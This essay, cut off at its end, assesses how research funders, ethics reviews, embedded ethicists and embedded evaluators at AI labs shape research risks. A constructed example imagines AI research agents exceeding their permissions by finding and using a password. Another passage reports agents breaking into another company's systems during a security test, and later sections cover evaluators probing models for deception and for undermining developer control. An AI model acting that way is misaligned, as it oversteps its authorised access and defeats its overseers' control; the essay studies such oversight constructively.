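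The existing evidence cannot show how much difference full delivery of RRI would have made. Braun, Loeber and Novitzky (2019), in *Lacking integration of societal needs and ethical concerns*, claim that the weak uptake of RRI "severely limits" the EU's ability to tackle grand challenges. But their project, NewHoRRIzon, had measured how far RRI reached documents and projects, not what the projects achieved or damaged. RRI's effect on risk is also unknown, because none of the evaluations of RRI in Horizon 2020 or at the British research council compared the risks of projects that practised it with those of similar projects that did not.

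Such a comparison would be difficult because serious harms are rare and may take decades to appear. A funder could more easily check whether teams that went through an RRI exercise changed their designs, safety tests or publication plans more often than comparable teams that did not. This would show whether the exercise had any practical effect, though not whether it reduced harm.

### Power, agreement and foresight

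Van Oudheusden blames the idea of responsible innovation itself. He argues that its advocates treat it as a reasoned discussion among people of goodwill and neglect power. NanoSoc's organisers expected participants to pool their views and arrive at shared solutions, but some participants thought the public needed to be taught about science, and others mainly wanted to influence policy. The organisers appealed for cooperation without success, and they could not make the institutes adopt anything the group agreed on.

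He recommends that organisers start from conflicts of interest, let participants negotiate the terms of the discussion, and connect it to elected bodies, which can enforce decisions. This is more realistic than hoping for consensus, although he bases it largely on one Flemish project. It would be hard to achieve because, as he acknowledges, politicians have little wish to hand over power. A process with real power also attracts people who want to capture it. A company with a large stake in a technology can pay someone to attend every meeting, while a patients' group may have to rely on a volunteer.

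Blok and Lemmens doubt that people would know where to steer innovation even if they had the power, because they disagree about what the problems are. Someone who thinks sustainable development requires a different food system will look for different innovations, and invite different partners, than someone who wants to replace one scarce ingredient. Blok and Lemmens also think companies cannot be as open as RRI demands, because a firm's advantage often lies in knowing something its rivals do not. Investors will want to make their own decisions because they carry the financial risk. A campaign group that shares responsibility for a product may lose its credibility if the product turns out badly.

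Their remaining doubt is about foresight. They argue that if nobody can predict the effects of an innovation, adding more people to the discussion will not help, and talk of responsibility for those effects becomes misleading.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because some effects are much easier to foresee than others. In the constructed example, the team can know before it starts that an agent might exceed its permissions, and can test for that, but it cannot know what thousands of such agents would do to scientific careers in 20 years. Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason to review a technology several times during its development, when people know more than they did at the start and the technology is still practical to change. The point about secrecy applies more to companies than to public funders, which can require disclosure as a condition of funding.

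### Legitimacy for its own sake

Public involvement may be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the direction of research, because citizens pay for the research and live with its results, and so have some claim to be heard. Van Oudheusden suggests judging a discussion by democratic standards such as fairness and reciprocity, as well as by whether it leads to better technology. On that view, NanoSoc could have succeeded as a democratic exercise without changing either institute's strategy.

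The claim is sound within its limits, but it depends on telling participants honestly what they can change. De Saille warns that consultation tends to increase distrust when others control the terms. A funder misleads a citizens' panel if it says the panel is shaping the future of AI but lets it choose only between two applications.

Good process can also become a substitute for rules. Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, analysed 49 AI policy documents published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international bodies, consultancies and other organisations in Europe and the United States. The documents strongly promoted codes of ethics but treated regulation cautiously, often warning that it might stifle innovation. Hardly any raised similar concerns about the codes. Ulnicane and colleagues cite experts who think that companies' promises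 to regulate themselves give policymakers a reason not to legislate. The documents cannot show that this was anyone's motive, and the EU did pass a binding law on AI in 2024. Still, a government that can already point to an ethics code is under less pressure to decide which systems are too dangerous to release.

### Scientific freedom

Some people would be glad that RRI had so little influence on research. In 1962 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described science as a republic, and de Saille uses his phrase for the view that political, social and ethical questions should not intrude on research. In 2014 the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups in the EU, objected to singling out research and innovation for special rules of responsible conduct, since all social activities have to comply with the law and with ethical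 expectations.

In a paper on responsible innovation for the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, Valdivia and Guston argue that the approach does not seek to slow innovation, because it adds to the options of researchers and businesses instead of restricting them. That may reassure a nervous scientist, but a policy that can only add options cannot remove a dangerous one, so it gives up any hope of controlling serious risks.

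A better reply to the argument from scientific freedom is that public funders steer research whenever they publish a call on a set topic. Scientists who apply have accepted that someone else will choose the subject, so the remaining question is who should have a say in that choice. The argument is stronger at the European Research Council, where scientists propose their own topics and often cannot tell in advance which will prove useful. Even there, it supports the freedom to choose a subject more strongly than the freedom to use any method, because a biologist who may not run one dangerous experiment can still study the same virus in other ways.

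## Does ethical review as a condition of a grant change the research?

Horizon 2020 did limit scientists' methods through one requirement that it enforced in every part of the programme, an ethics appraisal that teams had to go through before they could get their money. In the parts of the programme with published figures, reviewers attached conditions to more than half of the proposals in line for funding and refused almost none. The figures do not show whether the conditions changed what anyone did in the laboratory. Somewhat better evidence comes from Stanford University, where researchers must deal with the risks their project poses to society before they can get certain AI grants. A few of them could name something they had changed as a result.

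### The EU's ethics appraisal

Applicants first complete a checklist of ethics issues and explain how they will handle any that apply. Scientific reviewers then score the proposals. Only proposals in line for funding go to ethics experts, usually two, who can clear a proposal, clear it on conditions, or send it to a larger panel for a full assessment. Research on human embryonic stem cells always gets the full assessment. In one 2020 call, the larger panels had three to five members, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Mechanisms to prevent unethical research and funding* (2020).

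Any conditions set by the ethics review become part of the grant agreement. A medical team might have to file its hospital's ethical approval before recruiting patients, or appoint an independent ethics adviser. According to the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021), the applicants' self-assessment also becomes part of the agreement, so their own promises can bind them. Experts can check on a project while it is running. After a serious breach, the Commission can order an audit and may then amend, reduce or end the grant.

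Horizon 2020's checklist covered human embryos, human participants, human cells and tissues, personal data, animals, work in non-EU countries, and environment, health and safety. It also covered military uses, possible misuse of the results and "other" issues. Most of these categories are meant to protect people, animals or places that the research itself affects. Ethics experts were supposed to consider whether applicants understood the social impact of their work, but they had no say in whether the topic deserved funding. Harm that other people might do with the results came up mainly under misuse. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, misuse never made up more than 1.3 per cent of the issues that experts flagged in a year, while personal data made up between 20 and 30 per cent.

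The ethics appraisal was also separate from the scientific score. The advantage was that applicants could admit to a problem without losing marks, but they also gained none for thinking hard about their risks.

### Conditions for most, refusals for almost none

De Waele, Wizel and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*, counted the outcomes in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions over the whole of Horizon 2020. About 19 per cent of proposals ranked high enough for ethics screening, with these results:

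| Outcome of ethics screening | Proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared without conditions | 4,089 | 28% |
| Cleared with conditions | 8,275 | 56% |
| Not cleared | 1 | below 0.01% |
| Incomplete data | 2,359 | 16% |
| Total | 14,724 | 100% |

There may have been more than one refusal, because De Waele and colleagues could not tell from the database which proposals went on to a full assessment, where refusals are most likely. Still, *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) also describes rejection on ethical grounds as very rare. A low refusal rate could mean that the reviewers were too lenient, or that applicants knew the rules and did not propose work the EU would never fund, such as cloning a human being.

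Buljan and colleagues studied proposals to the European Research Council and the two main Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes, using calls from 2016 to 2019. Of 8,482 proposals in line for funding, 4,936 (58 per cent) received conditions. In those proposals, the experts identified more than twice as many ethics issues as the applicants had, and more than three times as many in physical sciences and engineering, which here includes information science. Applicants did no better in later years. These ratios probably exaggerate how much applicants missed, because they leave out proposals that passed without conditions, where applicants had either handled the issues properly or had none to report.

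A typical individual fellowship received three conditions, a training network six and a European Research Council grant eight. But a condition can protect somebody without altering the research, as when a team has to supply a permit for work it was going to do anyway. Neither group of researchers saw the text of the proposals, so they could not tell how often a condition changed an experiment. Reviewers recommended later checks for 458 of the screened Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals, about 3 per cent. De Waele and colleagues did not know how many of these checks took place or what the results were, and they knew of no audit in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie actions during the programme.

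Both studies had an author at the EU agency that managed the Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants. This gave the studies access to data that outsiders rarely see, but the agency also had an interest in the results.

Some scholars with experience of the system worry that ethical review lends respectability to research without improving it. The European Parliamentary Research Service summarises a 2019 article by Matthias Leese and colleagues, who had worked on ethics in EU security projects. They thought that ethicists could make abstract criticism useful in such projects, but that political and commercial pressure could reduce their role to mere "ethics approval".

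### AI joins the checklist

Horizon Europe added a category for AI to the checklist used in Horizon 2020. In a presentation on the new rules, Karatzas (2022) explained that if a project develops or uses AI, the scientific experts judge the system's technical robustness when they score the proposal for excellence. The ethics experts then take that judgement into account in their own review.

This was a larger change than adding a question to the application form, because applicants can now lose marks for a badly designed AI system. RRI was rarely among the scoring criteria in Horizon 2020. However, the change applies only to technical robustness. Applicants address other concerns about AI in the ethics self-assessment, which does not affect the score.

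The *Ethics Issues table* (2026) requires applicants who develop, deploy or use AI to explain whether it could raise concerns about human rights and values and, if so, how they will address them. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) gives transparency, human oversight and effects on fundamental rights as examples. It also lists AI that works closely with people among the "serious or complex" issues that can lead to a full assessment. The European Commission's *Ethics by design and ethics of use approaches for artificial intelligence* offers further guidance, but following it is optional.

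Unlike the six keys, these rules would require the team in the constructed example to declare its AI research agents. An expert who noticed how little supervision the agents had could then make an outside adviser or a later check a condition of the grant. But the question about human rights and values does not obviously lead a reader to ask what happens if an agent finds a password and uses it. A computer scientist judging robustness might think of that, while a data protection specialist might not. The outcome figures for Horizon 2020 do not show how well the AI question works, because they end before it was introduced.

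### Stanford's condition on AI grants

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), ethics committees that protect people who take part in research. Under federal guidance, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. An AI project without human participants therefore often gets no ethical review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* how they tried to fill this gap at Stanford. They persuaded an institute that funds AI research on campus to withhold each grant until the researchers had completed an "Ethics and Society Review".

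#### How the review worked

Applicants submitted a statement with their proposal, usually about a page long. They described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explained how they would build them into their design. The organisers added this second part after early applicants had named possible harms only to argue that they were unlikely.

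The institute used scientific merit to choose the proposals it wanted to fund, then sent them to a panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two members read each proposal, privately scored their level of concern, and wrote comments. The panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. Some teams then only received the comments, while others had to reply and, if necessary, revise their plans. The panel then made a recommendation to the institute, which made the final decision.

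In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. All six large projects and ten of the seed projects had to respond to the panel's comments, and three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41.

One of the large projects, on AI tutors, shows the process at its best. The panel worried that schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, that the data might leave out some groups of pupils, and that a system rewarded for keeping learners engaged might stop helping those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for use with a teacher in the room, test them with diverse groups, and work with experts in educational equity throughout. The first commitment is specific enough for a programmer to act on, and someone outside the project could check whether the researchers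 had tested the tutors with diverse groups.

In another case, a team developing a sensor for stress at work had recognised that employers or repressive governments could use it for surveillance. After a meeting and a written exchange, the panel accepted the researchers' promise to explain the sensor's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This was a modest safeguard, because an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore what the papers say.

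#### What researchers said afterwards

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 per cent thought the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67 per cent of those who had revised at least once. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, although 37 per cent of those who had not had to revise anything would do so only if it was compulsory.

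The interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change they had made. One team rebuilt its research question around privacy, and another researcher changed how the project worked with local experts. Six expected the review to shape their project but were too early in the work to say how. Five saw no effect, and one said that the panel's concerns might have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

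Just having to write the statement helped some researchers. An engineer whose team had spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology said, "We don't want to be embarrassed by not having thought about obvious downstream harms." Others complained that the panel raised concerns without saying how serious they were, or that a second round of questions felt like busywork.

None of this proves that the review caused the changes. There was no control group, and nobody measured the researchers' attitudes or habits beforehand. A few had applied to this programme because it included the review, so they may have cared more about ethics than most. The people who designed the process also evaluated it, although they brought in outside interviewers. The four specific changes are the most convincing evidence, because a researcher is less likely to invent a new research question than to tick "agree"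 on a survey. They show that this kind of review can change a project, but they don't establish how often it will.

#### The risks that came up

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panel raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The table below gives the number of projects in which each side brought up some of the main kinds of risk:

| Kind of risk | Researchers' statements | New points from the panel |
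|---|---|---|
| Poor representation of some groups in the data or among users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Affected people left out of design or deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use (people turning the technology to harmful ends) | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Malfunction or user error | 2 | 4 |

The panel was good at spotting groups who might suffer from a technology that worked as intended, but it raised malfunction much less often. The reason may just be that the projects dated from 2020, when few academic teams were building software that could act on its own. A funder of AI agents today would need a panel that considers malfunction as readily as bias.

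#### What the organisers reported in 2024

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, and involved more than 250 researchers, according to a letter from the organisers and their colleagues (Stanford HAI, 2024). They were responding to a request for advice on research ethics from the National Science Foundation, the main US public funder of basic research. Bias had come up in 80 per cent of the projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent, worsening inequality in 60 per cent and errors in the model or tool in 34 per cent. The last figure suggests that panels and researchers were paying more attention to malfunction than in the first year, although the categories differ too much for an exact comparison.

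The letter describes a case directly relevant to dangerous capabilities, in which a team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor who used the tool, but the panel asked for stronger measures. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for help. The organisers then began work on a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The template led the researchers to notice the hazard, and the panel pushed them to look beyond their first remedy.

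The organisers concluded that applicants need a template with specific questions, because many have no training in ethics. They thought reviewers should coach applicants rather than judge them, and should examine a technology in the setting where people will use it, since a diagnostic tool raises different problems in a clinic than in an insurance office. The foundation already required applicants to state how each project would benefit society, and the organisers suggested covering possible harms in the same statement. They also thought that adding one or two suitable reviewers to an existing panel might take less time than setting up a separate process.

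These are sensible suggestions from people with five years' experience. But the letter contains no new survey and no comparison with similar projects that did not go through the review. The claim that the review can influence researchers' later work is plausible and is supported by some of the early interviews, but nobody has tested it.

### Asking at the end

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, tried a different condition, which applied after the research was finished. Every submitted paper had to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering both good and bad consequences.

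Researchers had little reason to put much effort into the broader impact statement. The conference told them that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, though the call for papers said that a submission might be rejected on ethical grounds. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. The organisers later reported that about 9 per cent of submissions had no statement and that most of the statements they did receive were about 100 words long. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers. Many found the statement a burden, and most spent less than two hours on it.

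Nanayakkara and colleagues then read 300 of the statements from the 1,899 papers the conference published. One team worked through the consequences of its method for parole decisions, and several authors suggested ways to reduce harm. Others named a broad field of application without explaining how their work would affect it, wrote that the consequences depended on how people used the method, or mentioned only benefits.

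The exercise may have made authors more aware of such questions, and it reached far more people than Stanford's review did. But it could hardly have changed the papers. A team that discovers a serious risk the week before a deadline can describe it, add a warning or withdraw the paper, and withdrawing would mean losing a year's work. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, in which authors answer, among many other questions, whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. The checklist takes even less effort, though every author sees the question.

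Timing alone does not explain the difference between Stanford and NeurIPS. Stanford's researchers also wrote more, received comments from a panel and had money at stake.

### Why grant conditions matter for AI in Europe

For much academic AI research in Europe, the funder is one of the few outside bodies that can ask about risks before the work starts. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, does not apply to AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A non-binding recital says that researchers should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

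The exemption has a good purpose. A university group that builds a deceptive chatbot to learn how to detect deception should not have to follow the same rules as a company selling one. Other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to the group. But an AI research agent in a university laboratory can do damage long before anyone puts it on the market, and the AI Act largely leaves that stage to the researchers, their university and their funder.

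Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so grant conditions matter at least as much there. UK Research and Innovation's standard application form has the same question on ethics and responsible innovation for a team building AI agents as for a team of historians. Applicants describe the issues their work raises and how they will manage them, and anyone who sees none has to explain why. Reviewers score the answer, so it can affect who gets funded, whereas most of the EU's ethics appraisal cannot. But because the question is general, much depends on the reviewers' judgment. Two machine-learning teams could both write a competent page about bias even if only one of their systems was dangerous.

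### What gives a condition force

A condition has the most effect while the researchers can still change their plans and the funder still has the money. At the European Research Council, grant holders had to meet about three-quarters of the ethics requirements before signing the grant agreement. In the Marie Skłodowska-Curie schemes that Buljan and colleagues studied, more than 99 per cent were due after signing, typically in the third month of a fellowship or the twelfth month of a training network. Later deadlines can be reasonable if they come before the risky part of the work, but by then the team has its grant, and the funder has to take money back rather than withhold it. Buljan and colleagues had no evidence on which arrangement worked better.

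The terms also have to be in place before the award. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of AI in US federal grants (a NOFO is a "notice of funding opportunity"), points out that agencies can rarely add terms later. The study gives the example of the US housing department, which faced criticism over the misuse of its crime-prevention grants and banned automated surveillance in future ones.

Review can also come too early. One Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme funds fellowship programmes whose research topics are not yet known when they apply. In 2014 reviewers marked 21 of its 23 successful proposals for a later ethics check, which created a lot of unnecessary work. From 2015 they marked none, and the agency relied instead on compulsory reports during the project. A grant for "AI for science" can pose the same problem, because the team may switch to a more capable model halfway through.

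The reviewers' expertise matters as much as the timing of the review. The gap between what applicants and experts noticed was widest in physical sciences and engineering, so AI researchers are probably among those who most need a second reader, and that reader has to know the technology. For the research agents, at least one reviewer should understand how such systems get around their restrictions, and another should be able to judge who would be harmed if they did. Stanford's practice of pairing a reviewer from the project's field with one from outside it would suit this case.

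Making review a condition of funding brings in researchers who would otherwise avoid it. More than a third of the Stanford researchers who did not have to revise anything would skip a voluntary review, and others probably would too. The panel did not need to refuse anybody in its first year, but at least one member wanted to veto several projects. In the survey, 20 of 26 respondents thought the panel should be able to reject proposals, and one disagreed. In interviews, some of the engineers feared that reviewers would block important questions because of harms that might never happen. A funder can partly address that concern by publishing its grounds for refusal and letting applicants revise their proposals before it rejects them.

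This power extends only to the funder's own money. Bernstein and colleagues argue that their review does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for other funding, but so can a team with a reckless project. A national research council that pays for most of the work in a field therefore has much more influence over that work than a single institute does.

Follow-up is the weakest part of all these schemes. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that advance approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that reviewers should also look back at what happened. Under Horizon Europe, grant holders should report any substantial new ethics issue, but this depends on their recognising it. The applicants who received conditions had missed many issues the first time. Stanford's organisers planned to ask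 for a short update with each project's annual report.

For AI, such an update could be specific. The team with the research agents might have promised not to give them internet access until it had tested whether they stay within their permissions. A year later the funder could ask for the date of the test, the results and the date access began. If it asked every AI project for such evidence, it would learn how many promises researchers keep, which the figures from Brussels and Stanford don't measure.

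## What do ethicists placed inside a research project achieve?

Ethicists and social scientists who work inside a research project can change practical details of the work, and they sometimes persuade an organisation to set up new committees and procedures. There is little evidence that they change a project's aims. An ethicist in the team has one advantage over a grant panel, which reads a plan and perhaps a yearly update. She can be present when the programmers decide whether to give an AI agent internet access. Her influence then depends on whom she can talk to, who pays her, whether she can delay any of the work, and whether she can tell outsiders what she saw.

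### The Human Brain Project

The EU's most ambitious attempt at embedded ethics was in the Human Brain Project, a €1 billion programme of brain research and computing that ran from 2013 to 2023. Its Ethics and Society group was a division of the project, so the philosophers and social scientists belonged to the same consortium as the neuroscientists and shared their EU funding. The group studied possible consequences of the research, consulted citizens, and worked with "ethics rapporteurs", its contacts in the scientific divisions.

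Much of its advice concerned dual use, which usually means that civilian research can also serve military purposes. The EU funded the project on condition that its research was non-military, but an army or intelligence agency could still use the published results. The Human Brain Project's *SP12, EAB and Ethics Rapporteurs joint workshop on dual use* (2016) records that the group met the rapporteurs and the project's ethics advisory board in November 2016 to prepare recommendations. Citizens also made proposals in workshops and named who should carry out each one. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*, they widely supported the research but worried about how people might use it.

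The group published its opinion in December 2018. It had concluded that the line between civilian and military research was too blurred to be useful, since armies also pay for research that benefits civilians, and people often disagree about what counts as misuse. In the Human Brain Project's *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), the group's members describe how they urged regulators to concentrate instead on harmful uses, whoever was responsible. In the opinion, the group called for stronger oversight of military and intelligence uses. It also said, as Research Professional News reported, that openness made it harder to manage the uses of brain research responsibly, which was awkward for the EU because it was promoting open science at the time.

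The project then set up a dual use working group covering all its divisions. The Danish Board of Technology's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies* describes the working group as a consequence of the opinion. According to EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that the project left behind, the project added a task force on ethics and society in December 2019, chaired by its director general. Many of the ethics group's activities became regular tasks within the project, and researchers can still use the group's online guide to spotting worrying uses of their work.

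These are real achievements, and a task force chaired by the director general gave the ethicists a route to the top of the organisation. But the achievements are committees, procedures and guidance, not redesigned experiments or datasets that the project decided to withhold. Most of the evidence also comes from insiders. For example, a co-chair of the working group wrote *Governance of dual-use research in the EU*. Members of the team describe their approach in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, and concede there that legal compliance still tends to dominate RRI in practice.

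Neuroscientists, rather than the project's ethicists, prompted its largest change of governance. After the project's leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience from the core plan, more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter in July 2014, which hundreds more later signed. They objected to the project's narrow scientific approach and to its management, and threatened a boycott. A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research centre, recommended an overhaul, and in 2015 the project dissolved the three-member executive committee that had run it.

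The ethics group had been part of the project from the start, but the neuroscientists forced the change within a year. The project needed their cooperation and good opinion, and they complained publicly. They were mainly fighting over which neuroscience should get the money, so the episode is weak evidence of whether scientists would use the same power to prevent harm.

### Working through a researcher's decisions

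Erik Fisher, a scholar of science policy at Arizona State University, developed a more modest method that needs no committee. In Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist or philosopher typically spends about 12 weeks in a laboratory and meets researchers regularly to discuss whatever they are deciding at the time. The visitor works through the same four headings at each meeting:

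- opportunity: what decision or problem has come up;
- considerations: what matters to the choice, and to whom;
- alternatives: what else the researcher could do;
- outcomes: what might follow from each option.

In the invented project on AI research agents, a programmer might be about to give an agent a password so that it can rent computing time. She sees this only as a way to save an hour. When the visitor asks about alternatives, she may realise that an account with a spending limit would work equally well. The visitor can ask at the next meeting how it went, but does not tell her what to do.

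Fisher first tried the method in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado, and described the results in *Ethnographic Invention* (2007). A larger programme, which the US National Science Foundation funded from 2009, sent ten doctoral students to 20 laboratories in North America, Europe and Asia. The resulting changes were mostly practical, such as safer handling of materials or an adjustment to an experiment.

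Other studies looked mainly for changes in how researchers think. After working in two laboratories, Daan Schuurbiers reported in *What Happens in the Lab* (2011) that the conversations helped researchers improve their own work and, to some extent, question the values behind it. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2013) describes a trial of the method in a company, after which all the participants regarded thinking about social and ethical aspects as part of their job.

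The evidence is limited because each study involved only a few researchers, who had agreed to take part, and the visitor usually wrote up the results. A change to a procedure is still fairly convincing evidence, because the researcher has to keep working with it and is unlikely to make it just to please a visitor. The method's reach is also limited. A doctoral student can choose a less toxic chemical but not a different topic for the laboratory, and NanoSoc's organisers in Flanders found that enthusiasm at her level did not carry over to an institute's strategy.

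### The EU's sister projects

The companion projects in the EU's information technology programme, which Owen and colleagues call "sister projects" to the main research, kept ethics further from the engineers. They covered learning robots, large trials of internet-connected devices, and information technology in general. Their staff offered the technical teams a broader framework.

The finding that they left no lasting culture of RRI is an informed judgement, not a measured result. The paragraph containing it draws on text from Robert Madelin, who had run the Commission's department for digital policy and supported RRI there, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the results. The contrast with STIR also makes the finding plausible. Fisher's students discussed the next decision a researcher had to make, whereas an engineer could agree with all of a sister project's framework and find nothing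 in it about the sensor she was working on.

### Embedded ethics in AI projects

Few trials in AI have been published, and they describe the experience of working together better than its effects. *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2020) proposed that ethicists join medical AI teams from the beginning. Jonathan Hankins, writing for the Bassetti Foundation, reviews two later articles by people who did something similar.

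Andrés Domínguez Hernández and Richard Owen describe working with data scientists who were building software to detect misinformation. Together they identified choices in a model's development that could lead to different, and sometimes harmful, results, such as which statements to label as false in the training data. The group also produced joint recommendations. Domínguez Hernández and Owen worried that their criticism might end up as "ethics washing" for a technical solution. They suggest judging such collaborations partly by what the participants learn from each other. That measure is fair to the participants, but it doesn't show whether the collaboration changed the software.

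The other article is by Dafna Burema, who worked as an in-house AI ethicist and had to be a colleague, a researcher and an evaluator at the same time. She recommends treating the job like anthropological fieldwork, with patience, openness about one's role and an effort to build rapport. This is good advice for finding out what is happening in a project, since people tell a trusted colleague more than they tell an inspector, but rapport also makes it harder to write a damning report about them.

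### Ethics and safety teams in companies

Ethicists employed by a company have better access to its research than visitors do, but the company can take that access away. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired the team's other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on confidential data. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off the team that had helped its product designers apply the company's AI principles, though it kept a central office for responsible AI.

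In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set up a team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

These cases give a one-sided picture because the press reports when a company closes a safety team, but not when the team quietly fixes a model. Safety teams at these companies may well have prevented harm, but outsiders cannot check whether they did. The teams also lasted only as long as senior managers wanted them to.

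### Evaluators inside frontier laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested an AI model only in its final form, shortly before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

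On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that frontier AI developers let independent evaluators work inside their offices, and committed his own company to it. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge that day and promised "employee-like access". Most of the people involved are technical researchers, and their role is to give outsiders a judgement on a team's decisions, whereas embedded ethicists such as Fisher's visitors try to improve those decisions.

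Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior staff doing similar work, protection from retaliation, and no other significant business with the company. It would let companies redact reports only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as security or customers' data. It does not call for evaluators to have the power to delay a training run or a release.

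#### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic announced its first partner, the large consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business.

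Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is much closer to the letter. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

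METR was the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares the system to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

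#### What OpenAI put in place

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, and their terms were narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which analyses models' inner workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

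Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff were due to start six weeks of work in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Transluce controls its own report but cannot publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not learn from the report about the systems outsiders know least about. A board committee of OpenAI's parent foundation will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

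Conversations with staff are another weak point. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes they fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, noted that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

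Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, colleagues who heard the two employees' account would hesitate to approach an assessor.

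#### What deep access has revealed

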